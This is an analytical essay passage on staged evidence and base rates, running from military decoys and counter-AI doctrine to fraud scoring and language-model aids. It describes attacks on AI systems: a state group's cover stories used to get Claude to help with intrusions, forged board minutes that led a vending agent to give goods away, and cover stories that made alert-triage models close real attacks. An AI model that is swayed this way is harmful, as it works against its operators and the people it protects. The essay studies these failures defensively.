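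A decision aid that has learned what genuine documents usually look like and how they usually arrive will give a careful forgery a high score and a strange but genuine document a low one. Analysts who feed it material should avoid giving an item extra weight because it was hard to get, unless the opponent would have found that difficulty hard to arrange.

### Confusing an enemy or convincing one

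Military writers distinguish between making an enemy less certain of the truth, which the US Army calls ambiguity deception, and making it certain of something false, which the Army calls misdirection. The planted map was misdirection. As an example of ambiguity, suppose an attacker can strike one of two places and the defender can guard only one. If the defender chooses at random, the attacker has a 1 in 2 chance of finding the target undefended. Adding a plausible third target raises the chance to 2 in 3, and with n plausible targets it is 1 − 1/n.

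A deceiver can threaten only so many targets before the defender becomes suspicious. The planners who disguised the Allied invasion of Sicily dropped their pretended threats to northern and western France and to the islands of Pantelleria and Lampedusa because they feared the Germans would find so many threats hard to believe. They also realised that Sicily would stand out as almost the only place nobody was threatening.

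A deceiver may also lack the resources to stage all the evidence that a big operation would produce. In 1941 Germany tried to hide its preparations for attacking the Soviet Union by pretending that it was about to invade England. The fake plan had eight infantry divisions landing at four places on the south coast. The army held landing exercises and gave soldiers swimming lessons, but it could spare only 5 landing barges and 10 fishing boats because real operations took priority. According to the US Army manual, nobody would have believed in such a fleet.

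### Armies that rely on AI

Until recently, people fooled sensors to fool the commanders who read the reports, though computers have done some of that reading for decades. In the 1960s and 1970s, the US Air Force used computers to process signals from sensors hidden in the jungles of Laos and find North Vietnamese supply convoys. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges that the expensive system was mildly successful at best and that people on the ground easily fooled it.

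Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that armies' growing use of AI to analyse large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a military strategy. The United States uses a system called Maven for tasks including choosing targets in the Iran conflict. Russia, China and Israel are adopting their own decision aids, and Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases.

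Some of the planned inputs are easy for an outsider to produce. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines a collection of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Some asked for software that would predict social unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data. Anyone able to run a network of fake accounts could influence such software without access to a Chinese computer. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so they are better evidence of what the military wants to try than of what it uses.

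Human supervision may not catch the resulting mistakes. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo, warns that such systems can lead to misidentified targets and unintended escalation even when a person formally remains in control. Probasco and colleagues add that the Chinese military sees decision aids as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. An officer who needs the aid because of inexperience is also less likely to notice when someone has deceived it.

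### Decoy drones

Russia's drone attacks on Ukraine are the best-documented recent large-scale use of decoys. Since 2024 Russia has mixed armed Shahed and Geran drones with unarmed foam or wood decoys called Gerbera and Parodiya. Maurin (2026) reports in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* that both decoys carry a lens that reflects radar strongly enough for defenders to treat them as armed drones. He cites media reports that half of the drones in these attacks were decoys.

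Ukraine has long known about the decoys, so they do not depend on Ukraine holding a false prior. Even if an aid correctly gives each drone a 50% chance of being armed, the defenders still have to decide whether to shoot. Maurin puts a decoy at under $10,000 and a Western surface-to-air interceptor at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A defender who destroys a decoy with a $500,000 interceptor spends at least 50 times what Russia spent on the decoy.

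Ukraine responded by making drones cheaper to shoot down. Its Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500, a quarter of the price of a $10,000 decoy. Defenders could therefore remove much of the decoys' advantage without being able to tell which drones were armed, though a better classifier would still save some interceptors.

This is good evidence that decoys can waste expensive missiles, but much weaker evidence that staged signals mislead trained models. Maurin fought in Ukraine and has since founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys, so he has a commercial reason to believe that they work on machines. Yet he calls the effect on automated classifiers his own proposal, not an observed result. He saw Russian soldiers, not machines, react to a fake radio call.

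Maurin hypothesises that a new decoy may fool a classifier the first time it appears, but that a system trained on confirmed examples will then recognise it. He also hypothesises that even a decoy the system rejects might first use up analysts' attention or computing time.

The history of chaff suggests that a decoy can stay useful after the enemy recognises it. Chaff is strips of material that aircraft drop to confuse radar. During the Second World War the British hesitated to use it, partly because they had no defence against it and feared that Germany would copy it. The US Army notes that chaff was still effective decades later, and concludes that planners often worry too much about losing a deception by using it. Axelrod's model, in which each use may destroy the deception, fits chaff badly because chaff works by filling a radar screen with echoes. An operator can know what it is and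 still be unable to find the aircraft.

Research on deception in this war is scarce too. Ryan and Singer report that only a handful of the tens of thousands of public reports on the lessons of Ukraine cover it. They also quote a 2003 RAND report that found the scientific literature on deception by animals richer and more rigorous than the literature on deception by armies. No public source covered here measures how often staged behaviour has fooled a military model in combat. The claims about AI that follow rest mostly on plans, exercises and theoretical arguments.

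### Invented phone users

In September 2026 the Pentagon invited companies to design small devices that imitate the phones of people who do not exist. According to Military Times' *Pentagon wants to use AI generated personalities for decoy cellphones* (2026), the project is meant to counter an enemy with access to a phone network. Such an enemy can learn people's daily routines, locate sensitive buildings from clusters of phones or periods of silence, and notice changes in routine that suggest an important visitor or a coming mission.

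Each device would run at least two AI "personas", and later four or more, whose signals would imitate a real person's pattern of life. The device would weigh less than two pounds and run for up to 36 hours on a battery. It must at least defeat basic traffic analysis, and is eventually meant to defeat tracking by advanced AI. The first phase covers only a design and algorithms, and a prototype would follow in the second.

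Suppose 400 phones are normally active at a base and 60 soldiers leave on a secret mission with their phones switched off. The count would drop to 340, which is easy to notice. Thirty of the devices, with two personas each, could bring it back to 400. But software that tracked individual phones could detect that 60 familiar ones had disappeared and 60 new ones had appeared.

The base could switch the decoys on weeks earlier, so that they were familiar too. The normal count would then be 460, and it would drop to 400 when the soldiers left. To hide both signs, the decoys would have to copy the departing soldiers' phones, or the base would have to swap real and invented users so often on ordinary days that a swap no longer suggested a departure. The second method is conditioning, and it would have to begin long before the mission.

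Armies have long used similar methods to deceive signals analysts. In 1941 Japan used decoy radio signals to persuade American analysts that its fleet was at home when it was sailing towards Pearl Harbor. What is new in the Pentagon's plan is generating each person's routine automatically, which could make it easy to stage a whole population. The project would have to test whether current AI can do this well enough to fool another AI.

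### Chinese plans to deceive AI

Chinese military writers treat an enemy's AI as a target in its own right. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a doctrine of "counter-AI warfare" that targets data, algorithms and computing power.

Only some of these methods are staging. An army that uses coatings and transmitters to give one vehicle the radar, heat and vibration signatures of another is staging evidence, because the enemy's sensors correctly measure what is there. Slipping corrupted examples into the enemy's training set is poisoning, and flooding its sensors with noise is meant to exhaust its computers. Chinese analysts also recommend moving in unexpected ways to disrupt models that have learned how forces usually move. Unlike staging, this makes an army look unusual to the model, so a good aid might at least become less certain.

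The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues that the United States should secretly poison the data that enemy military AI learns from.

The most vivid evidence for the Chinese approach comes from an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Blue side used AI-assisted targeting to shell the Red side's artillery and appeared to destroy it. When Blue's guns began to move, the organisers stopped the exercise and announced that Blue had already lost more than half its firing units. Red's commander explained that decoy guns and imitation signatures had drawn Blue's fire, which revealed where Blue's guns were.

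An exercise like this can show that a tactic is possible, but not how much of the mistake was the AI's, because there was no second exercise in which human analysts looked at the same decoys without software. The explanation also comes from the winning commander.

China's military also worries about its own models. In 2023 one of its drone regiments added "real and fake targets" to a drill to make pilots practise telling them apart. Its newspaper, *PLA Daily*, has warned that commanders can become dependent on technology and recommended war games in which officers receive bad advice from an AI and must decide when to overrule it.

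### Whether more sensors will expose the fakes

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues that better computers will help deceivers more than they help people trying to detect deception. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) made an early version of this argument in *Military Deception*, predicting "fog of war machines", automated planners that would work out how to confuse an enemy's sensors and software.

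Part of the case is that an army has better data on its own forces than its enemy does. It can measure its vehicles and radio traffic as often as it likes, use the data to train a generator of fake signals, and check the fake signals against real ones. The enemy has to learn from what it intercepts, some of which may already be fake.

Geist and Blumenthal also suggest that an army could put signs of fakery into its genuine signals. Suppose that a telltale flaw appears in 80% of fake signals and 2% of genuine ones, a likelihood ratio of 40. If the army adds the flaw to its genuine signals until 80% of them have it, the ratio falls to 1, even though the fakes are no better than before.

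In a later book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Geist gives two reasons why more data will not solve the problem. *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin's (2025) review of the book, explains both. The first is that data may be unreliable, so an analyst needs a theory about which data to discount. More data of the same kind can't supply that theory, because it may be unreliable in the same way. The example bank had this problem when its labels recorded patient fraudsters as honest customers.

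The second reason is that the number of possible explanations grows very quickly. If a sensor detects 20 vehicles and each could be real or a decoy, there are about a million combinations, and with 40 vehicles about a trillion. Software can avoid checking them all if it can judge each vehicle separately, but that is harder when the vehicles' positions and movements only make sense together. Extra sensors rule out some explanations but increase the work of comparing the rest.

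Lin, who admires the book, points out two limits to this second argument. It concerns the worst possible battlefield, and a system may do well on typical ones. An approximate answer may also be good enough and much easier to compute, provided that the designers' simplifying assumptions are correct. These are strong reasons to doubt that computational difficulty alone makes the task hopeless, but they are less reassuring against an opponent who knows the assumptions and can arrange a battlefield that violates them. The first argument seems more important for staging, since a faster computer would not help identify which records to distrust.

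Other analysts expect wider sensing to overcome deception. Lin cites Rose Gottemoeller's concern that sensors everywhere and the analysis of very large data sets could together reveal even mobile missiles and submarines. Paul Bracken has suggested that AI will combine data from many kinds of sensor to reveal more than any one of them could. Ryan and Singer take AI-assisted deception seriously, but they also note that commercial satellites now give almost every army a way to see through some deceptions.

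The best reason for this hope is that a fake has to match the real thing on every sensor that observes it. A foam drone with a radar lens imitates an armed drone's echo, but a camera or microphone may still distinguish the two. The CIA's maxims include a related rule from the British scientist R. V. Jones, that deception gets harder as the victim gains more channels of information. But Chinese planners already discuss copying a vehicle's radar, heat and vibration signatures together. Each extra signature makes a fake more expensive, although an opponent may be willing to pay for it if the target is important enough.

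Past predictions of a fully visible battlefield have not come true. In 1996 the US Air Force's chief of staff predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find and target anything that moved on the surface of the earth. That period is over, and Russia's wooden drones still make Ukrainian defenders use up interceptors. But the people who now recommend deception assume that sensors work. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) advises American ground units to assume that the enemy is always watching them and to control what it sees. Maurin likewise argues that troops can no longer rely on hiding while they move. Better sensors seem to have made concealment harder and given armies more reason to stage what the sensors record.

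Lin expects nuclear powers to react in the same way. If an enemy's sensors began to threaten a country's missile launchers and submarines, that country would add decoys and other countermeasures, and could test them in advance against a simulation of the attack. Forecasting better sensors while assuming that the hidden forces will behave as before is the same mistake as building a fraud model on the assumption that criminals won't adapt to it.

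Widespread staging would also make honest evidence less useful. Geist and Blumenthal warn that countries sincerely trying to build trust by showing each other their forces would struggle, because neither could rule out that the other's display was fake. Tucker (2026) reports a related warning from a US special operations leader in August 2026, in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. A country that has learned how easy it is to fake quiet bases and routine phone traffic may not believe these signs even when its rival is at peace.

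## What language-model aids take for granted

Some decision aids are language models that read requests, documents and logs. Their expectations are harder to inspect than those behind a fraud score. An analyst can see what Banksealer treats as normal for a customer by looking up how often that customer has made each kind of payment, but a language model has no such table. It has learned from its training text that people who ask for a security scan usually work in security, and that board minutes usually come from a real board, but nobody has recorded the probability it assigns to either.

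An operator can estimate a model's prior only by giving it many cases and counting its answers, and the count changes with the wording of the question. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) gave eight language models 200 hotel reviews, half genuine and half invented. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku judged 79.5% of the reviews honest when the question was neutral, 65.5% when it mentioned that a review might be deceptive, and 55.5% when it stated that half of them were. A company that tested Haiku with one wording and used it with another would not have measured the prior it was relying on.

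### Playing a plausible role

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude to break into computer systems. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the group told it they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software also divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful.

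The story was plausible because real security firms do this kind of work every day. Suppose that 98 of every 100 people who ask a model for a security scan are real testers and two are intruders. All 100 can type that they are testers, so the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the chance that a given requester is an intruder is still 2%. A model that becomes more likely to help after reading the claim is giving weight to evidence that anyone can easily produce.

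Anthropic eventually noticed the group because the activity went on for so long. At its peak the software sent thousands of requests, several per second, a pattern that no single task would have revealed. But the report covers only one group, which Anthropic caught, so it doesn't show how often such stories work or how often Claude refuses them.

Forged papers fooled an AI agent that ran a vending machine. In an article that To Vima republished, Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal describes a test in the Journal's office in November 2025. Anthropic and a start-up called Andon Labs had a Claude-based agent stock the machine and set its prices. One journalist invented a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, told the agent it had broken the rule, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. The agent cut every price to zero.

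Anthropic then switched to a better model and added a second agent as chief executive. For a while the pair refused discounts. Then another journalist produced a PDF that supposedly proved the business was a public-benefit corporation devoted partly to fun, along with minutes of a board meeting that had never happened. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the chief executive's powers and all sales for profit. The shop agent passed this on to the chief executive, which accepted it after some discussion, and everything was free again.

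Unlike a patient fraudster's account history, these papers were false, and asking Andon Labs would have exposed them. The second agent offered little protection because it relied on the same papers. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested the agent had lost track of its goals because its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, had filled up. Anthropic also said the model had fewer safeguards than the models it offers customers. The test therefore shows that forged papers can work on such an agent, but not how well they would work on a carefully protected one.

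### Attacks that look like routine work

Security teams receive more alerts than they can read, so a language model that closes the harmless ones would save them a lot of time. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested this on a simulated company with 200 employees and more than 400,000 logged events a day. The simulation included 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembled them, such as nightly backups and emergency repairs.

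Conventional software combined suspicious events into alerts. It detected 39 of 73 attacks in a day and a half. A language model then read each alert, with up to 25 of the events behind it, and could close the alert as harmless. Its instructions were to treat everything in the logs as untrusted. An attack disappeared from the analysts' queue if the model closed every alert about it.

| What sorted the alerts | False alarms a day | Detected attacks that disappeared |
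|---|---|---|
| No language model | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| Flash-Lite, with stricter limits on what it could close | 7.3 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |

Either model would remove about 90% of a team's false alarms, but it would also discard 31% to 44% of the attacks the team had already detected. A team that counted only false alarms would not notice this loss.

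In those runs the attackers didn't try to influence the model. Canale then had another model write text for the fields that an attacker controls, such as the reason given for a request. That model saw only the verdict and could try again. Direct orders to classify the alert as harmless hardly ever worked. Cover stories worked much better, such as a claim that an engineering team had authorised the activity for an urgent repair. The logs accurately recorded what the attacker had typed, and the instruction to distrust them didn't help much because nothing in an ordinary-sounding reason looks suspicious to a model.

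Canale also trained a small open model to sort alerts, and the results suggest how a model can acquire an expectation that nobody chose. In the main part of the reward, the model got 1 point for closing a false alarm and 0 for sending it to an analyst. For a real attack, it lost 1 point for closing the alert and gained 0.5 for sending it on. If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, closing it scores (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, on average, and sending it on scores 0.5p. Closing therefore has the higher average score whenever p is below 0.4.

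Few security teams would ignore an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack. But after this training, the model wrongly closed 43% to 86% of alerts about attack types it had not been trained on, up from 36%. Canale considers the reward a likely explanation but could not confirm it.

The model did far less damage when a fixed rule limited what it could decide. In Canale's complete system, which also had better detection software, the rule sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. Of 127 detected attacks in three simulations, 102 reached the analysts regardless of the model's answer, and Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25. In three new simulations, it lost 4 of 23. Canale also tried cover stories on seven attacks, but they hid none of them because each attack also set off an alert that the attacker's text could not reach.

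These simulations contained about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would face, and 57% of the alerts concerned an attack. If a model had learned from its training text that most alerts are false alarms, as they are at most companies, that expectation would have been wrong here. This may explain some of the lost attacks, though Canale did not test it. The same expectation could also lead a model to dismiss an attack on a real company.

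### Claims published in bulk

An opponent can also publish the same claim on many web pages, which may end up in a model's training text or in the search results a chatbot consults before answering. *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, 2025) reports that the misinformation tracker NewsGuard found a Moscow-based network called Pravda spreading falsehoods to influence chatbots rather than to persuade readers directly. According to Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site, leading chatbots repeated the network's content 33% of the time in NewsGuard's test.

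Euronews (2025) describes one such claim, that the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. It came from a fabricated news report with an AI-generated imitation of his voice. Six chatbots repeated it as fact, and several linked to Pravda sites.

NewsGuard's regular audits cover false claims from many sources. Mezha reports that chatbots repeated 18% of them in 2024 and 35% a year later. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the figure above 28% in January 2026. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that before the 35% result, companies had updated their chatbots to search the web and to decline fewer questions. Chatbots that answer more questions have more chances to repeat false claims, so the rise from 18% to 35% doesn't necessarily mean that models became more likely to accept them.

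Academic researchers found much lower rates. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims. According to a summary by UTS (2025), an Australian university, 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites.

The choice of chatbots explains only part of the gap. The academics didn't test Inflection's Pi or Perplexity, which repeated 57% and 47% of the false claims in NewsGuard's 2025 audit. But both studies included ChatGPT, which repeated 40% in NewsGuard's audit.

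The questions probably matter more. NewsGuard takes its questions from a catalogue of false claims already spreading, so its rates measure how chatbots handle known falsehoods, not everyday questions. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references they found to *data voids*, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches for such a subject may find only the network's pages.

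A data void can also close once someone rebuts the false claim. One of NewsGuard's questions was whether Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social. In the academic study, this question produced no references to Pravda sites (appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*). In the UTS article's test, ChatGPT and Copilot called the claim false and linked to fact-checkers. Audits run before anyone has rebutted a claim will therefore tend to find more repetition of it than audits run later.

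Suppose, with invented figures, that chatbots repeat 50% of false claims that fall in a void and 2% of the rest. An accurate audit of these same chatbots would find a rate of 34% if two thirds of the claims it tested fell in voids, but 5% if only one in 16 did.

Professionals who use decision aids are likely to ask questions that few reliable pages cover. An analyst who asks about a clash near a small village will find fewer such pages than someone who asks about a famous politician, so an opponent may need to publish only a few pages to dominate the results. An opinion article from CEPA, an American policy institute, makes the broader claim that AI systems treat frequency as credibility. But the low rates for claims that fact-checkers have answered suggest that repetition alone is often not enough.

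Models can also take account of who published a claim. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, agents based on Google's Gemini identified all the news sites that NewsGuard classes as unreliable, but had trouble recognising the reliable ones. They also rejected 77% of the sites that human participants considered reliable, although the participants' ratings hardly matched NewsGuard's, so their judgement is a poor standard. An aid that rejects so many sites would be hard to fool with a network of obscure websites, but it might also reject a true report from a good local newspaper.

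### Truth bias and lie bias

A judge with a *truth bias* tends to believe people, and one with a *lie bias* tends to disbelieve them, whether or not they are honest. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people were telling the truth. When people described their feelings about friends, the model judged 71.7% of the statements true and was right 57.7% of the time, its best result. When interviewers questioned people about cheating, it judged that more than three quarters of them had cheated and were lying about it.

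In one study described in Higley (2025), *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, the model correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. If half of the people were lying, it would be right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. If 90% of them were honest, it would be right only 26% of the time. Markowitz and Levine saw this happen in interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time. With a realistic share of liars, the model's accuracy was 15.9%.

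The same model was too trusting in one setting and too suspicious in another. An opponent who knew this could stage the setting as well as the statement, for instance by lying in a friendly conversation instead of a formal interview.

Most other measurements have found a truth bias. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock reported that early chatbots judged between 67% and 99% of statements true, compared with 59% to 64% for people. Results on the hotel reviews varied more. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) repeated the test with six of the models Barkett and colleagues had used, and the models judged between 30.5% and 92.5% of the reviews honest. All six date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not apply to newer models.

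The reasons models give for their judgements may help explain their mistakes. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that models often treated factual plausibility as a sign of honesty, and that they excused lies because the writer sounded sincere, expressed emotion or told a coherent story. A careful deceiver supplies all of these, and a language model can too. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026), a language model reworded lies to get past a trained lie detector and succeeded 90.6% of the time, compared with 52.7% for people.

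A user who has fallen for a deception can make the aid less accurate. Jittham had a simulated user contradict each model's first answer. All six models then judged more reviews honest, by about 11 percentage points on average, and their mean accuracy fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. Since the user disputed both kinds of answer, the models must have dropped judgments of deception more readily than judgments of honesty. The exact size of the effect is doubtful because the reported numbers of changed answers don't match the fall in accuracy, but an opponent who deceives an analyst may not need to deceive the aid separately.

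### Whether stronger models see through staging

Canale's results are the best evidence that stronger models resist staging better. Flash-Lite closed 19 of the 46 attack cases chosen for that test even without a cover story. It closed another 6 after the first cover story, and the total reached 34 (74%) within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed 4 of its 28 cases without a cover story, another 4 after the first one, and no more after that, for a total of 29%. However, the attacker had only four attempts against Gemini 4.

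The stronger model was still far from safe. It lost 12 of 39 detected attacks when nobody was trying to mislead it, and an attacker might need only one success. The newer vending-machine model also resisted simple requests for discounts but then gave in to better documents, and an opponent who sees a crude story fail can write a better one.

Training a model to reason step by step before answering does not reliably help either. In the tests by Barkett and colleagues, such models judged 59% of the hotel reviews honest on average, closer to the true share of 50% than the other models' 71%. But DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, judged 92.5% of the reviews honest in response to the neutral question, compared with 60% for its ordinary model, V3. In Jittham's test, reasoning models became 11.3 points more trusting under pressure, and the others became 11.0 points more trusting.

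### Odd scenes and false ones

A stronger model may detect more odd details in a document without a reliable estimate of how often documents with such details are false. The Belgian officials who dismissed the genuine German invasion plans could spot odd details, but they didn't know how often such details meant a document was false.

Suppose a company's aid reads 1,000 supplier documents a year and correctly marks 50 as odd, perhaps because of an unfamiliar signature. If 5 of the 50 are forged, an odd document has a 10% chance of being forged. The next year, a gang sends another 45 odd forgeries. Now 50 of the 95 odd documents are forged, or 53%, although each one looks as odd as before. If the gang had copied ordinary documents instead, the forgery rate among odd documents would have stayed at 10%, and 45 of the 995 ordinary-looking ones, or 4.5%, would have been forged. A model could not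 work out the new rate in either case by reading one document more carefully.

A model given the correct base rate still has to work out which documents are false. When Barkett and colleagues told models that half of the hotel reviews were deceptive, the share that Claude 3.5 Haiku judged honest moved close to half, but its accuracy fell to 55.5%, from 62.5% with the neutral question. With only 200 reviews, that fall could be due to chance. OpenAI's o3 scored 67% with both questions, and 74.5% when the question only mentioned that a review might be deceptive.

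The share of a company's documents that are forged also depends on what its opponents are doing this year, which a model can't learn from older text. The company has to estimate that share from its own checks, such as phoning a random sample of suppliers on numbers it already had.

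## Estimating a probability when the base rate may be manufactured

To estimate how likely an account is to be fraudulent, a bank has to guess what share of fraudsters behave well for a year or so before they steal. Phoning a sample of customers wouldn't reveal how many are doing this, because they would keep acting honestly on the call. The guess matters a lot for some of the bank's decisions and very little for others.

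### One account, step by step

The bank should begin by stating the hostile hypothesis in terms that a later event could confirm or refute. Here it is that the account holder will try to take money belonging to someone else. Suppose this is true of 1% of 100,000 accounts. (All the figures for this bank are invented.)

The bank then splits the fraud hypothesis into an unstaged form, in which the fraudster made no preparations, and a staged form, in which the fraudster tried to keep the account clean for a year. It needs to estimate separately how likely a clean year is under each. Suppose 90% of honest accounts have a clean year, compared with 5% of unprepared fraudulent ones. Suppose also that 40% of fraudsters try to stage a clean year and 95% of those succeed.

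Finally, the bank considers the customer's current request. Suppose the customer asks for a large transfer, and that 0.1% of honest accounts with a clean year do this, compared with 50% of fraudulent ones.

| Type of account | Number | With a clean year | Also requesting a large transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 99,000 | 89,100 | 89 |
| Fraudulent, unstaged | 600 | 30 | 15 |
| Fraudulent, staged | 400 | 380 | 190 |

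Of the 89,510 accounts with a clean year, 410 (0.46%) are fraudulent. Of the 294 that also request a large transfer, 205 (70%) are fraudulent. If no fraudster staged anything, only 50 fraudulent accounts would have a clean year. They would make up 0.06% of accounts with a clean year, and 22% of the clean-year accounts requesting a large transfer would be fraudulent.

As a formula, the odds of fraud are

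π/(1 − π) × [(1 − s)u + sv]/h × f/g

Here π is the base rate and s is the share of fraudsters who stage. The chance of a clean year is u for an unprepared fraudster, v for one who stages and h for an honest customer. The chance that an account with a clean year makes this request is f if it is fraudulent and g if it is honest. With the figures above, the odds of fraud are 1/99 × 0.41/0.9 × 500, or about 2.3 to 1.

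Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, give the general version. To find how likely a malicious case is to produce the observed evidence, they add up the probabilities of every original behaviour that the opponent could have turned into that evidence, each weighted by the chance that the opponent would do so. They assume nobody alters innocent cases, so an aid that must also resist staged false alarms would need a similar sum for innocent cases.

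The request is such strong evidence because a fraudster can fake a year of ordinary payments but must eventually ask for the money. The fraudster can still make the request less suspicious by asking for less. If 5% of honest customers with a clean year made requests of that size, there would be 4,455 of them alongside the 205 fraudulent customers, and the probability of fraud would be 4.4%.

### Which decisions depend on the guess

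Suppose the transfer is for $10,000, which the bank loses if it pays a fraudster. A phone call to the customer costs $50 and stops 70% of frauds. Holding the transfer until the customer visits a branch stops every fraud but costs the bank an average of $3,000 in lost business for each honest customer. If p is the probability of fraud, a call costs $50 + $3,000p on average and a hold costs $3,000(1 − p).

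| Share of fraudsters who stage | Fraud probability after a clean year | After the request as well | Average cost of calling | Average cost of holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% | 22% | $707 | $2,343 |
| 10% | 0.16% | 44% | $1,370 | $1,680 |
| 20% | 0.26% | 56% | $1,740 | $1,310 |
| 40% | 0.46% | 70% | $2,141 | $909 |
| 100% | 1.05% | 84% | $2,576 | $474 |

Holding the payment becomes cheaper than calling once about 14% of fraudsters stage what the model expects. To choose between the two, the bank only needs to know whether the share is above 14%. Paying without any check is a mistake whatever the share. If closing the account required 90% certainty, no share would justify closing it. A yearly document check that costs $10 per clean account and saves $3,000 for each fraudster it finds would be worthwhile once the share reached about 28%.

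If such a table shows that no decision changes within the plausible range, the operator does not need to determine the share. If a decision does change, the literature offers three ways to proceed.

### Keeping the measured rate

One option is to keep using the rate in the records, because they describe real fraudsters, while the 40% is a guess, and most opponents may never stage anything. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, complain that game theory tends to recommend expensive protection because it assumes an opponent who does as much damage as possible. Real opponents are often less ruthless and calculating.

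Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, measured how much this kind of caution can reduce accuracy. They trained an image classifier to withstand an attacker who benefits from any mistake. On unaltered pictures it was right 79.8% of the time, compared with 93.1% for a classifier with ordinary training. The size of that drop is a poor guide to fraud, but caution can also cost the bank money. If nobody stages, calling about every large request from a clean account costs roughly $81,000 per 100,000 accounts, and holding all those requests costs $267,300.

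However, even rare staging can change the decision. Holding becomes cheaper once 14% of fraudsters stage, which is only about 136 of the 100,000 accounts. These accounts matter because so few honest customers make the request. The measured rate also comes from a period when fraudsters may not have known that a clean year earned them lighter treatment. Using that rate is reasonable for decisions that the table shows are insensitive to staging, or where preparation would cost an opponent more than it could bring in. The rate is a poor guide to the request an opponent would have prepared for.

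### Choosing by the worst case

An operator who cannot justify a single probability can use a range of probabilities instead. This approach is part of *robust Bayesian analysis*, which Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. A common decision rule is *gamma-minimax*, which chooses the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss over a set of priors. The rule gives the ordinary Bayesian answer when the set contains one prior and the plain minimax answer when it contains all possible priors, as *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) explains.

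The bank can know its maximum expected loss without assuming a value for the share. Holding costs $267,300 per 100,000 accounts whatever the share, since only honest customers cause a loss. Calling costs the most, $1.45 million, if every fraudster stages, so the bank should hold. It only has to check the two ends of the range, because the cost of calling rises in a straight line with the share. *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) notes that the expected cost of any fixed classifier also changes in a straight line with the prior.

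But with a range of 0% to 100%, the least plausible case can determine the decision. *Discrete Box-Constrained Minimax Classifier for Uncertain and Imbalanced Class Proportions* warns that the usual minimax answer can be too pessimistic when its worst prior is unrealistic, and its method lets experts set bounds on the prior. If the bank's experts are sure that at most 10% of fraudsters stage, calling costs at most about $218,000 and is the better choice.

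Data can sometimes supply the bounds. Kinsey's survey describes a defence against a poacher who skews the rangers' estimate of how strongly poachers favour higher payoffs. The rangers work out the lowest and highest values that the honest data could have had, then pick the patrol plan with the best worst case over that range.

Another way to define a range of priors is to trust the measured prior except for a small share of cases. The range then contains every prior of the form (1 − ε)π₀ + εq, where π₀ is the measured prior, ε is the small share and q is another distribution. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied how far the answer can move within such a range. Suppose the bank trusts its records, which show no staging, but allows 0.4% of accounts to be of any type. The probability of fraud after the large request is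 then 22% if those accounts are all honest and 71% if they all belong to fraudsters who stage, a difference large enough to change the bank's decision.

Using ranges can also have the strange result that new evidence makes an estimate less precise. Suppose the bank knows that exactly 1% of its accounts are fraudulent but has no idea how many fraudsters stage their records. A clean year then gives a fraud probability anywhere from 0.06% to 1.05%, and a blemished year gives one from 0.5% to 8.8%. Whichever record it sees, the bank goes from a precise 1% to a range that includes 1%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes this effect, called *dilation*, and the dispute over whether it discredits such ranges. The effect seems reasonable here, because the bank can't know what a record indicates without knowing how often records are staged.

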